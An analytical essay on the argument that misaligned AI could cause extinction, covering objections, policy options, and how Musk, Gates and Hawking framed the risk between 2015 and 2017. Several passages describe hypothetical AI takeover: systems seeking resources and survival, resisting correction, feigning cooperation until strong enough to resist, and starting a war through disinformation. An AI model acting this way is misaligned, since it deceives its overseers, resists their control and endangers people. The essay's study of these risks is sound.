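Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, but worry could instead lead to familiarity, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship where Field did the work. Field gave participants a short text to read, in some cases an essay by Russell on misaligned goals, and their views barely changed. That counts a little against unfamiliarity being the main cause of scepticism, though five minutes' reading is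 a weak test. And 51% of respondents expected sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, many of them without knowing the name for this idea.

People who know the argument well are not neutral judges of it. Carlsmith notes that the people he discusses it with most are heavily selected for being worried about it, as he is. No large group of experts without a prior interest in the answer has studied the argument closely.

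### Whether anything could prove it wrong

Khlaaf complained in Scripps News that claims nobody can disprove resemble religious ones. That complaint applies to the probabilities as well as to the methods of killing, because waiting to see what happens is a very poor test of them. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the chance of extinction in the next ten years is 10% or zero. If humanity survives the decade, she should lower her confidence in the 10% view only from 50% to about 47%. If humanity died out, nobody would be left to record it.

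The premises are easier to test than the conclusion. Carlsmith chose 2070 partly so that he and many of his readers could expect to see his claims confirmed or refuted. He says he would worry a lot less if he learned that one of them was false. A long stall in AI progress would count against the claim that people will build a superintelligence. The claim that training may fail to instill the intended goals would look much weaker if developers learned to read a system's goals directly and kept finding the intended ones through generations of more capable systems.

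Khlaaf's objection succeeds against anyone who treats an AI system's bad behaviour as proof of danger and its good behaviour as a sign that it is hiding something. Defenders of the argument can avoid the objection by stating in advance which results would lower their probability estimates. Few people who publicly give such estimates have done so.

Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told AFP in a report that Prothom Alo published that percentage predictions of doom are "absolutely unscientific". He is right if "scientific" means based on measurement. But he also said that the situation is still controllable, which is a judgement about the same probability without a number. Carlsmith argues that numbers communicate a guess better than a phrase like "significant risk" and make disagreement more productive. Abbass's warning is most useful against false precision. It would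 be foolish to choose a policy because a survey's average was 18% rather than 10%, but the difference between one in ten and one in a million matters a great deal, even when both are guesses.

### Small chances of enormous losses

Some critics accept that the risk may be above zero but deny that it should govern what we do. If a loss is large enough, even a minute probability of it gives a large expected loss. In a story by Bostrom, an unarmed mugger persuades the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising a reward so vast that even a tiny chance of getting it seems worth the money. Arguments about extinction can work the same way if they count everyone who might ever live. With 10²⁰ possible future people, a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction means an expected loss of 100 million lives, and preventing it would outrank most of what governments do. Yet nobody can tell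 a one-in-a-trillion risk from a one-in-a-quadrillion risk. Opposite policies may also both carry risks of that size, since building AI might kill everyone and failing to build it might leave people without a defence against something else.

*Big bang, low bar* answers critics who dismiss existential risk from AI as hypothetical. It defends a more modest principle: the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. People apply this principle to nuclear reactors and aircraft, and it doesn't commit anyone to paying Pascal's mugger.

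The mugging objection is correct about tiny probabilities, but most of the estimates in the table are not tiny. With 8.3 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction is an expected loss of 83 million lives, not counting future generations. To put the risk at one in a billion, someone would have to give each of the five premises a probability of about 1.6%, or be almost certain that one of them is false. The objection is somewhat stronger if people answer "1%" only because they are reluctant to answer "zero", which is hard to detect in a survey.

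### Who gains from the warning

The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reports a suspicion that the biggest AI companies stress the danger because they want regulation that would keep new competitors out. Prothom Alo mentions another suspicion, that frightening claims make AI look powerful and therefore worth investing in, just as Anthropic and OpenAI prepare to sell shares to the public.

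These motives are a good reason to discount what company employees say about things that outsiders can't check. In an interview described in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encourages people to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her. But a speaker's motives don't make a premise false, and anyone can examine the premises. Many of those who worry also have little to sell. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company, and most of the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys do not work for the leading companies. Swoboda and colleagues add that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. An AI company that would lose billions in a slowdown likewise has a financial motive to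 call AI safe.

### Whether it distracts from present harms

In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and others have also argued that talk of extinction diverts attention from biased decisions, false information and invasions of privacy. Such talk could divert attention even if the argument that AI could cause extinction is sound.

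In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI threatening humanity's existence. Others read headlines about its present harms or its benefits, and a comparison group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

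The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants in every group rated as more likely than existential ones. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. The third and largest experiment found no such drop.

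This is good evidence against a simple version of the objection, in which worrying about one danger leaves people less able to worry about another. But reading five headlines once differs from following the news for years, and the experiments did not measure how legislators spend their time or foundations spend their money. On legislation, Swoboda and colleagues point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills against deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. They accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing biased material from training data may do nothing to prevent a takeover. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 call for a pause, so a reader who discounts the views of company staff because of their interests should apply the same caution here.

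### Whether human failings are the real danger

Another reply is that AI is dangerous only because people are careless, greedy or gullible. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it as an argument about priorities. In their reconstruction, AI can threaten humanity's existence only if human failings contribute, so reducing those failings would reduce the risk. We already have other reasons to reduce them, so there is little need to spend much on studying superintelligence or AI takeovers.

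The first objection is that the conclusion doesn't follow, because people can work on both human failings and AI takeovers, and may need to study takeovers to learn which failings matter. An airline that knows most crashes involve human error still has to find out which errors cause them. The second objection is that some disasters may not require a human failing. Researchers working separately might each act sensibly and still produce a dangerous combination of ideas. A supporter could answer that not noticing the combination was itself a failing, but then almost every technological accident would count as a human failing, and the claim would no longer help anyone decide what to fix.

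The reply is right that the danger would begin with human mistakes, such as rewarding the wrong behaviour or releasing a system too early. The third premise describes these same mistakes. But the reply is wrong to treat them as the whole danger. A company can recall a badly tested car without the car resisting, whereas a capable system with the wrong goals might try to stop people from correcting it. Better management would then no longer be enough to fix the mistake.

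### What different probabilities would justify

Even with a reliable estimate of the probability, deciding what to do would also require knowing how much a measure would lower the risk and what drawbacks it would have.

Safety research requires the least agreement about the size of the risk. Suppose a research programme would cut the risk by a hundredth. If the risk is 1%, the programme would lower it to 0.99% and save an expected 830,000 of the 8.3 billion people alive. If the risk is one in a million, it would save an expected 83, and the money might do more good elsewhere. Most AI researchers seem to think the risk is high enough to justify more safety research. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, their median estimate of the risk was 5%, and 69% said society should give safety research more priority than it did.

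Regulation has a greater downside because it delays useful products, but people can support it without believing that extinction is likely. Abbass, who rejects the percentages, still wants governments to regulate AI and to adapt quickly as it develops. Russell wants a licensing system like those for aviation and medicine. Some rules would reduce misuse and fraud as well as the risk of takeover, which makes them easier to justify if takeover is unlikely. In September 2026 Newsom signed laws that create a framework for independent organizations to assess AI systems and a register of AI auditors. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute panel gives a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

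Slowing AI development makes sense to someone who thinks the risk is substantial and that extra time would reduce it. Turner, who estimates the risk at one in three, wants governments to monitor large computing centres and license the biggest training runs, which would slow those runs while letting smaller companies carry on. He values the extra time because he thinks making AI trustworthy is a scientific problem people can solve. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

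A halt has the largest drawbacks. David Krueger, who runs the non-profit Evitable, says "we need to stop AI now", and Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence until a federal regulator sets safety rules. If advanced AI would prevent a million deaths a year, a ten-year halt would mean ten million more deaths, or about 0.12% of the people alive. The halt would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.12 percentage points. Anyone who puts the risk at 10% will think a halt could easily lower it by that much.

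But the calculation assumes that a halt would lower the risk. If only the most careful companies stopped, less careful ones would take the lead, which was Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge. A halt that collapsed after five years might be followed by a rush, with far more chips available. Enforcement could also be dangerous. According to International Business Times, Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that data centres in countries that broke the limits should be open to air attack. Such an attack could start a war between nuclear powers, and taking that risk makes sense only to someone who, like Yudkowsky, thinks the alternative is almost certain death.

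People who give similar probabilities therefore act in opposite ways. Hubinger puts the risk above 10% and works at Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, who thinks AI companies are gambling with everyone's lives, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. In interviews that SMARTmania describes, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the risk at 10% or more, which he calls absurdly high, and says he would leave if he did not believe his work reduced it. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, puts it at about 50% and thinks companies could stop without waiting for their rivals. They disagree largely about what other companies and governments would do next, which even someone certain of all five premises might not know.

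## How Musk, Gates and Hawking put the argument, 2015 to 2017

Many people outside the field first came across the argument in a remark by Musk, Gates or Hawking. None of the three did research on AI safety, and they made their remarks in interviews, question-and-answer sessions and tweets, where people rarely lay out all five premises in order. Their statements differ a good deal in how much of the argument they contain. Hawking gave nearly all of it in an online question-and-answer session. Gates stated the central worry in one sentence but never explained why it might come true. Musk's most famous remarks contain almost none of the reasoning, though some of his less famous ones contain more.

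### Musk

In June 2014, discussing his AI investments on CNBC, Musk said he liked to "keep an eye on what's going on" and mentioned the *Terminator* films. In August he recommended Bostrom's book in a tweet that compared AI with nuclear weapons. On 24 October, answering an audience question at a conference of MIT's aeronautics department, he guessed that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat". He said that with AI "we are summoning the demon", and compared its developers to the man in stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon.

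Reports of that evening differ on who Musk said wanted regulation. The Register (2014) reports him saying that scientists increasingly favoured some oversight. In Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) and an account by CSER, Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, he says that he himself was "increasingly inclined to think" there should be some. The second version is more likely to be right because two accounts agree on it. If it is, his 2017 call for regulation was not new.

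The demon became Musk's most quoted image, and it is a poor guide to the argument. It does convey that people might build something they wrongly expect to control, which is part of the first and third premises. But demons are wicked, and the argument concerns a machine that has nothing against people. A listener who took the image seriously would conclude that the machine must be malicious, an idea Bostrom had tried to dispel.

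On 15 January 2015, Musk committed $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit led by Tegmark, for research on keeping AI beneficial. Many AI researchers had just signed an open letter from the institute calling for work to make sure AI systems do what we want. Musk said he gave the money because leading researchers thought AI safety important and "I agree with them" (Siegel, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*). According to CSER (2015), most of the money was for technical AI research, and the rest was for related work in fields such as economics, law and ethics.

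Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* reports that the institute used the gift to fund 37 projects. It set aside $1.5 million for a research centre run by Oxford and Cambridge, and paid $136,000 for a study of how to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control". Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) adds that the Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable funder, also contributed to the centre. The programme as a whole addresses the third premise, because it funded research on how to make systems do what their makers intend. The weapons study instead concerns what armies might do with systems that work as intended.

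On 29 March 2015, Musk compared AI to early nuclear research at the Boao Forum for Asia, a conference on the Chinese island of Hainan. He spoke at a breakfast meeting hosted by Robin Li, the head of the Chinese search company Baidu, according to *Tech tycoons' take on innovation in BFA* (Liu, 2015). CSER's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artifical Intelligence* (2015) quotes him as saying that releasing nuclear energy is easy but "containing that energy safely is very difficult". He concluded that people should put "vastly more effort" into making AI safe than into advancing it, because the result might be as bad as a nuclear meltdown.

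This is a better comparison than the demon, because nobody thinks a reactor is wicked. It also contains a definite claim, that people may learn to build powerful AI before they learn to control it. The comparison does not fit the fourth premise, because a reactor has no goal and so has no reason to hide its faults from inspectors or stop anyone from shutting it down. If AI were like a reactor in this respect, engineers could make it safe the way they made aircraft safe, by studying each accident and changing the design.

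On 11 December 2015 Musk and Sam Altman became co-chairs of OpenAI, a new non-profit research company. Nine donors, including Musk, Altman, the investor Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud-computing business, together committed $1 billion. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of this in the next few years. It wrote that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and shared by as many people as possible. Its researchers would publish their work, and it would share any patents with the world. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever signed the announcement, so it is evidence of what Musk was willing to fund, not of how he would have put the argument himself.

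OpenAI's plan makes good sense if the danger is that one company or government will control powerful AI, but much less if the danger is misaligned superintelligence. If nobody knows how to keep such a system under control, publishing the methods only increases the number of people who might build one. The plan is also in tension with what Musk had said at Boao nine months earlier, since OpenAI's stated goal was to "advance digital intelligence" for everyone's benefit. A defender could answer that a careful laboratory at the front of the field has more influence over how others build AI than a charity giving out grants. OpenAI hinted at this in its announcement, saying that once human-level AI comes within reach, it will matter to have a leading institution that puts a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest.

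Musk came closest to Bostrom's reasoning with a strawberry-picking example in *Vanity Fair* in 2017. O'Reilly's *Strawberry Fields Forever* relays a retelling by the columnist Matt Levine, in which someone gives an AI the job of picking strawberries and it keeps redesigning itself to do the job better. In time it may conclude that it could pick the most strawberries by destroying civilization and planting strawberries everywhere.

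The story contains all five premises, at least in outline. The machine becomes vastly more capable, but its goal doesn't improve. Its makers asked for strawberries and left out everything else they cared about. To grow more, it needs the land that people live on, and it takes that land. The story differs from the paperclip maximizer mainly in its choice of product, which is a good one because farmers do want machines that pick fruit. But it has the weakness that Petersen found in the paperclip story, since it works only if the goal is a bare count of fruit.

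### Musk's call for early regulation

On 15 July 2017 Musk told the National Governors Association in Providence, Rhode Island, that AI is a "fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization" (WBUR, *Elon Musk Warns Governors*). *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'* (Morris, 2017) reports that he called AI a rare case in which governors had to regulate before anything went wrong, because by the time they reacted it would be too late. He contrasted it with car accidents, plane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food, none of which had threatened civilization as a whole.

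The contrast contains a real argument, though Musk stated only part of it. Governments usually learn to regulate a technology from its disasters, as when they required seat belts after decades of road deaths. This method fails if the first serious disaster could kill everyone, or if it leaves behind a system that prevents people from correcting the mistake. Whether AI poses that kind of risk depends on the fourth and fifth premises, and Musk gave the governors little reason to believe either. He relied instead on his own authority, saying that he had access to "the very most cutting edge AI", which nobody in the room could check. The best AI of 2017 could play Go and label photographs, so having seen it up close was weak evidence about superintelligence.

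His second reason for regulation was competition. He argued that companies can't slow down by themselves, because their shareholders will ask why a competitor is moving faster, and that only a regulator can make every company pause at the same time and check that its work is safe. This familiar argument doesn't depend on superintelligence, so someone who thinks the idea of extinction is absurd could still accept it for self-driving cars.

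Musk also said that an AI without a body "could start a war by doing fake news and spoofing email accounts". In the case that Morris describes, an AI tries to raise the value of investments in the defence industry and uses hacking and disinformation to set off a war. This illustrates instrumental reasoning well, because the AI's goal is a higher share price and war is only a means to it. The example also makes it easier to believe that software could cause physical harm, since people would do the fighting. But it stops short of extinction, as even a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. In the same session Musk predicted that robots would be able to do everything, "bar nothing", which is a claim about jobs.

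Musk's remaining statements that year were tweets, and they moved further from the topic of misaligned goals. In August, when North Korea was threatening a missile strike on Guam, he wrote that AI posed "vastly more risk than North Korea". He attached a picture with the words "In the end the machines will win" (Segarra 2017, *Elon Musk*). He gave no reason in the tweet for either claim.

On 4 September 2017 Musk replied to recent remarks by the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, about what leading the world in AI would mean for a country (Fortune, 2017). Musk said that national competition for superiority in AI was the "most likely cause of WW3 imo" (in my opinion). Futurism's *AI Goes to War* quotes him adding that one of the AIs, rather than a country's leaders, might start the war if it judged that striking first was the "most probable path to victory". Newser's *Elon Musk Sees AI as 'Most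 Likely Cause' of WWIII* reports that he expected governments to take AI from the companies that developed it "at gunpoint, if necessary".

The AI in these tweets is only partly misaligned. It tries to win for its own side, as its makers presumably intended, but it starts a war that no leader ordered. The war in the first tweet doesn't require any misalignment, because two governments could go to war over AI that always did as it was told.

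### Gates

Gates gave his clearest statement in an interview that the online magazine Backchannel published on 21 January 2015. The journalist Steven Levy asked him whether AI threatened society or human survival. Gates distinguished two threats. One was that AI would replace workers faster than societies could adjust, which he didn't expect to be dramatic within ten years but thought could be within 20 to 30. The other was "the longer-term problem of so-called strong AI", which would control resources and have goals "somehow conflicting with the goals of human systems". He thought both deserved study. He was "certainly not in the camp" that wanted to stop or slow things down, but he said his view was closer to that of Musk and the computer scientist Bill Joy than to Google's.

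The forum post *Bill Gates* reproduces the answer, and a commenter there found it odd that Gates had aligned himself with Joy. Joy's 2000 essay, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, had argued for halting research in robotics, genetics and nanotechnology. Gates evidently shared Joy's worry but did not support his proposal.

In his sentence about strong AI, Gates summarises the argument. He assumes that people will build such a system and that it will have power, and he identifies the conflict of goals as the source of danger, without mentioning malice or consciousness. But he uses "somehow" in place of most of the reasoning. He doesn't explain why a clever machine need not care about people, why its makers might fail to instil that care, or why its goals would bring it into conflict with anyone.

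A week later, on 28 January, Gates answered questions on Reddit. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* records that a user asked him how much of an existential threat superintelligence would be and whether encrypting all internet traffic could protect us. Gates ignored the part about encryption and wrote that he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". He expected that machines would at first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be good for people if they managed it well, and that a few decades later the machines would be intelligent enough to worry about. He agreed with Musk and said he didn't understand "why some people are not concerned".

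Headlines emphasized that last remark. Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* also included his statement to Backchannel that he wasn't trying to slow things down. In the rest of the session, Gates described a Microsoft project called Personal Agent, which would remember things for its users and help them decide what to pay attention to. According to The Fiscal Times, he also assured a questioner that programming was still a safe career for now. The Reddit answer made far more headlines than the interview but contains less of the argument. In it, Gates predicted that machines would become very intelligent but didn't explain why that would be dangerous.

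At Boao that March, Gates told Li that he took the risk as seriously as Musk did, and he recommended Bostrom's book. He asked of people who dismissed the problem, "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?" Gates also called the research programme that Musk was funding "absolutely fantastic", according to *Gates & Musk discuss AI* (Tegmark, 2015). Tegmark ran the institute that administered the programme, so he had an interest in reporting the praise, but he included a link to the video.

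By March 2016 Gates was describing a different danger. A Reddit user asked whether he agreed with Musk and Hawking that AI posed an existential threat and that governments should regulate it. Hutt, in *Bill Gates on Reddit*, quotes his reply that he hadn't seen "any concrete proposal" for how to regulate AI. He thought the idea worth discussing because he shared the two men's view that there are dangers "when a few people control a platform with extreme intelligence", which he described as dangers of power "and eventually control". The danger in this answer comes from the people who own the AI, which serves them well. "Eventually control" might mean that the AI escapes from its owners, or only that they come to control everyone else. Gates was not summarizing Hawking accurately, since Hawking had said something quite different on Reddit five months earlier, but the worry does match the purpose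 for which Musk had helped to found OpenAI.

That summer Gates recommended *Superintelligence* again at a technology conference, where he also called AI "the holy grail" of computer science. According to the World Economic Forum's *Bill Gates*, he paired the book with *The Master Algorithm*, Pedro Domingos's introduction to machine learning, and had not signed the 2015 open letter.

In September 2017 Gates gave a joint interview with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. VentureBeat quotes Gates as saying that the control problem Musk worried about "isn't something that people should feel is imminent". He added, "This is a case where Elon and I disagree." He said people shouldn't panic about the problem or "blithely ignore" the fact that it could emerge eventually.

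### Whether Gates changed his mind

Gates said "I agree with Elon Musk" and, less than three years later, "Elon and I disagree," but his remarks about timing and remedies suggest that he had not changed his mind.

| Date | Danger Gates named | When he expected it | What he wanted done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 January 2015 | Job loss; strong AI with conflicting goals | Jobs in 20 to 30 years; strong AI "longer-term" | Study, without slowing down |
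| 28 January 2015 | Superintelligence | A few decades after machines do many jobs | No proposal |
| March 2015 | Superintelligence | No date | Research on safety |
| March 2016 | A few people controlling extreme intelligence | No date | Discussion of regulation |
| September 2017 | The control problem | Not imminent, but possible eventually | Neither panic nor neglect |

Gates and Musk were further apart in 2017 than in early 2015, mostly because Musk had changed. Gates said in January 2015 that the problem was decades away, which is consistent with his saying in 2017 that it was not imminent. He had also rejected slowing down from the start. Musk was mainly paying for research in early 2015, but by July 2017 he was telling governors to get on with regulation "pronto".

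His emphasis changed between 2015, when he was puzzled that others weren't concerned, and 2017, when he was worried that they might panic. He may also have become less confident that the problem would ever arise, since "could emerge" is a little weaker than his earlier prediction that machines would become intelligent enough to be a concern, but nobody can tell because he never gave a probability. The more interesting shift came in 2016, when he went from warning about a machine with its own goals to warning about a machine controlled by a few people, apparently without noticing that these are different dangers.

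### Hawking

Hawking also made his best-known statement on the subject in 2014, when he told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He reasoned that such a system would redesign itself faster and faster, and that people, limited by slow biological evolution, would be unable to compete. He gave the first premise and skipped to the fifth. Losing a competition isn't usually fatal, and Hawking didn't explain why the machine would compete with people for anything. He and Musk both signed the open letter in January 2015.

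Hawking supplied the missing steps on Reddit. He invited questions in July 2015, and his answers were out by 9 October (Feltman, 2015, *Stephen Hawking says 'women are the most intriguing mystery' in Reddit AMA*). *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reproduces his answers about AI. The first question came from a teacher of AI who always ended up having what they called "The Terminator Conversation" with students. The teacher told the students that software has no motives or evil morality and is dangerous only because it ruthlessly optimizes a function that people wrote, and asked Hawking whether he disagreed.

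Hawking largely agreed, and blamed the media for suggesting otherwise. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he wrote. A superintelligent AI would be extremely good at achieving its goals, and people would be in trouble if those goals weren't aligned with theirs. He asked the teacher to imagine being in charge of a hydroelectric project that would flood an anthill. The ants would drown even though the teacher didn't hate them.

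Hawking made the rest of the argument in his replies to other people. When one asked whether a creature could be more intelligent than its creator, he answered that an AI better than people at designing AI might improve itself until its intelligence exceeded ours by more than ours exceeds that of snails. Another asked whether machines would have a drive to survive. Hawking replied that an AI "can in principle have any drives or goals", which is the orthogonality thesis. He then credited Omohundro with the idea that an extremely intelligent AI would probably come to seek survival and resources as a step towards whatever goal it had. He wrote that this could cause problems "for humans whose resources get taken away".

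Only the third premise gets little support. Hawking wrote that people are in trouble "if" the goals aren't aligned, and that it might take decades to work out how to create beneficial intelligence. He didn't explain why training or design might go wrong. Much less evidence was also available in 2015, since the boat that went in circles and the agent that ignored the coin both came later.

To show that something can be cleverer than its creator, Hawking pointed out that people are cleverer than their ape-like ancestors and that Einstein was cleverer than his parents. But Einstein's parents didn't design him, so a chess program that beats its programmers would have been a better example. Hawking's comparison with ants in the way of a dam conveys indifference very well, but it only shows what would happen if the premises were true and gives no reason to believe them. Unlike the ants, people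 could also foresee the danger, and they would be the ones building the AI.

Hawking's best answer was to a biologist who objected, as LeCun and Pinker also have, that a designed machine need not share the goals of evolved creatures. Hawking agreed, but gave the standard reply, which is Omohundro's reasoning about resources.

Hawking wrote that researchers had no consensus on when human-level AI would arrive, so people shouldn't trust anyone who claimed to know that it would or wouldn't happen in their lifetimes. Asked about unemployment, he described a different danger, in which machines do exactly what their owners want. Everyone could live in leisure if people shared the wealth that machines produced, but most people could end up "miserably poor" if the owners successfully lobbied against sharing it. He thought the trend so far was towards the second outcome.

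Hawking returned to the subject in April 2017, in a video speech to a technology conference in Beijing. The full text appears in 知识分子's *霍金最新演讲:让人工智能造福人类及其赖以生存的家园* (2017). He gave his fullest statement of the first premise, saying that there is no real difference between what a biological brain and a computer can achieve, so computers could in theory match human intelligence and then exceed it. He also came nearer to supporting the third premise, saying that the long-term concern was losing control through superintelligences "that do not act in accordance with human wishes" and that existing tools such as reinforcement learning were inadequate to prevent this. He went further than Gates ever did by suggesting that perhaps everyone should "stop for a moment" and direct research towards AI's benefits to society as well as its capability.

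In other parts of the speech, Hawking was less clear than he had been in 2015. He warned that AI might develop "a will of its own", which suggests the rebellious robot that he and the teacher had both dismissed. He also repeated his sentence about the end of the human race. In 2014 it had been about machines that redesign themselves, but this time his example was powerful autonomous weapons, and he went straight on to the campaign for a ban on nuclear arms. When the investor Kai-Fu Lee asked him how to restrain the large internet companies, he talked about personal data and encryption and did not mention the power that AI might give those companies.

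### Four dangers in the same warning

All three men mixed the misaligned goals of the argument with other dangers, usually without marking where one ended and the next began.

| | Misaligned goals | Concentrated power | Job loss | Arms race and weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | Strawberries, 2017 | OpenAI, December 2015 | Governors, July 2017 | Tweets on world war, September 2017 |
| Gates | Backchannel, January 2015 | Reddit, March 2016 | Backchannel, January 2015 | Not in these statements |
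| Hawking | Reddit, October 2015 | Reddit, October 2015, on the owners of machines | Reddit, October 2015 | Beijing, April 2017 |

Mixing these dangers together matters because evidence for one is often not evidence for another. A governor who had watched factories in her state replace workers with robots had good reason to believe Musk about jobs. But those robots did what their owners wanted, so they gave her no evidence about whether a superintelligence would. A listener who thought a world war over AI was far-fetched might also have dismissed the rest of what Musk said, including the parts that don't depend on such a war.

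The remedies also conflict. Spreading AI widely, as OpenAI first planned, makes it harder for a few people to control it but gives more groups the chance to build a misaligned system. Putting all advanced AI under one government would end the race between companies but create the concentration of power that Gates described in 2016. Solving the control problem would not help people who had lost their jobs to machines that worked as intended. Anyone who wanted to act on the warnings from Musk, Gates and Hawking would first have had to decide which worry to address.

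An arms race gives each side a reason to cut its tests short, which makes the third premise more likely to hold. Musk made the same point about companies in his remark about impatient shareholders. But he presented the race mostly as a danger in its own right, and in his tweets of September 2017 he never connected it with goals that go wrong in training.

### How much of Bostrom survived

Bostrom's book was a common source, and Musk and Gates both recommended it. Sam Harris' *Superintelligence* (2017) records that Musk sat on a panel with Bostrom at a conference in Asilomar, California, in January 2017. Musk and Hawking both advised the Future of Life Institute, and Gates cited Musk. Their agreement was therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent judges would have been.

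Bostrom's explanation of how an ordinary goal becomes dangerous suffered more in retelling than the rest of his reasoning. In one of his examples, retold in The Fiscal Times, people give a superintelligence the goal of making them smile. A person might tell jokes, but the machine paralyses their faces into permanent grins because that is more efficient. Bostrom used such cases to show that the failure lies in the goal, and then argued separately that most goals give a machine reasons to gain power. Hawking kept both steps. Musk kept them only in the strawberry story, and Gates kept neither, although his sentence about conflicting goals is compatible with both.

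In these statements, all three also left out Bostrom's idea that a misaligned system might cooperate for as long as cooperation served its goal. The idea would have helped Musk most, because he told the governors that regulators must act early. The possibility that a system might behave well until it is strong enough to resist is the main answer to the obvious reply that regulators could wait until a system misbehaved and then step in.

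They also differed from Bostrom in how sure they sounded. Bostrom left the date open and argued that catastrophe was a serious possibility. Hawking also left the date open, but he often said that AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, which leaves out every outcome in between. Musk's story of the demon always ends badly. Gates was the most moderate of the three, and his views on timing and likelihood were probably the closest to what most researchers then believed, but he gave his listeners the fewest reasons for them.

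### Later positions

Hawking died in March 2018. Musk left OpenAI's board that year and in 2023 founded his own AI company, xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, which Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes him as controlling. He has continued to give high odds of disaster while competing to build the technology, and in 2024 he put the chance that AI would end humanity at 10% to 20%. Fortune's *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for* (2025) shows that he still allowed for a bad outcome. Gates wrote in July 2023 that the risks were "real but manageable", but in a memo of August 2026 he saw "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" on the current course. That September he told *Meet the Press* that AI was powerful enough to drive events that "cause a billion deaths". Scribner (2026), in *Bill Gates warns AI is powerful enough to cause "a billion deaths"*, presents this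 as a warning that AI could wipe out humanity, but Gates was talking about people using AI with ill intent, and he added that it was "pretty hard to get to 100%". Osmonbekov (2026), in *'A billion deaths': Bill Gates warns about AI in the wrong hands*, reports that he fears engineered diseases most and considers misuse an imminent risk that outweighs the longer-term one of AI escaping human control. Gates is far more alarmed than he was in 2017, but mainly about misuse, and he still sees the control problem as a future one.

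## How researchers and executives answered them, 2015 to 2017

Researchers and executives who disagreed with Musk, Gates and Hawking rarely addressed the argument premise by premise. Some thought superintelligence was too far off to work on. Others were confident that people would keep control of it, and a few objected mainly to the warnings' effect on public opinion. Hardly anyone argued that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be harmless.

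### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, gave the most quoted reply. In February 2015 he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. According to Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he accepted that in a few hundred years people might have colonized Mars and be dying of pollution there, but said "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He was still using the comparison two years later.

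Ng claimed that the danger is far off and that nobody can do anything useful about it yet. He based the first claim on how narrow the AI of the time was. Most of its commercial value came from supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples to match one kind of thing to another, such as photographs to the names of the objects in them. He told Fortune (2015) that people learn in many other ways, and that researchers hadn't yet found the right ideas for getting machines to do the same.

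The second claim is more important. In an interview that Ciencia en Canoa (2015) reposted, Ng asked how we can "productively worry" about crowding on a planet where nobody has set foot. He told a conference in March 2016 that he didn't object to committees studying the risk but didn't want to sit on one (Fortune (2016)). His objection is about how researchers should spend their time, so someone could accept all five premises and still agree with it.

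The comparison with Mars makes waiting look safer than it may be. A colony would fill up slowly and visibly, and people could stop sending settlers once it became crowded. If the fourth premise is true, the makers of a superintelligence might not be able to correct a mistake after noticing it. Russell later suggested a closer comparison, in which we move everyone to Mars without considering what they will breathe.

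### Two polls

Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, polled other researchers on when they thought we would achieve superintelligence, as Bostrom defined it. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent his single question to 193 of its fellows, who have had long and distinguished careers in the field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 replied. Nobody chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni considered anything beyond 25 years to be past the foreseeable horizon. He concluded in *MIT Technology Review* that September that few experts believed AI was a threat to humanity.

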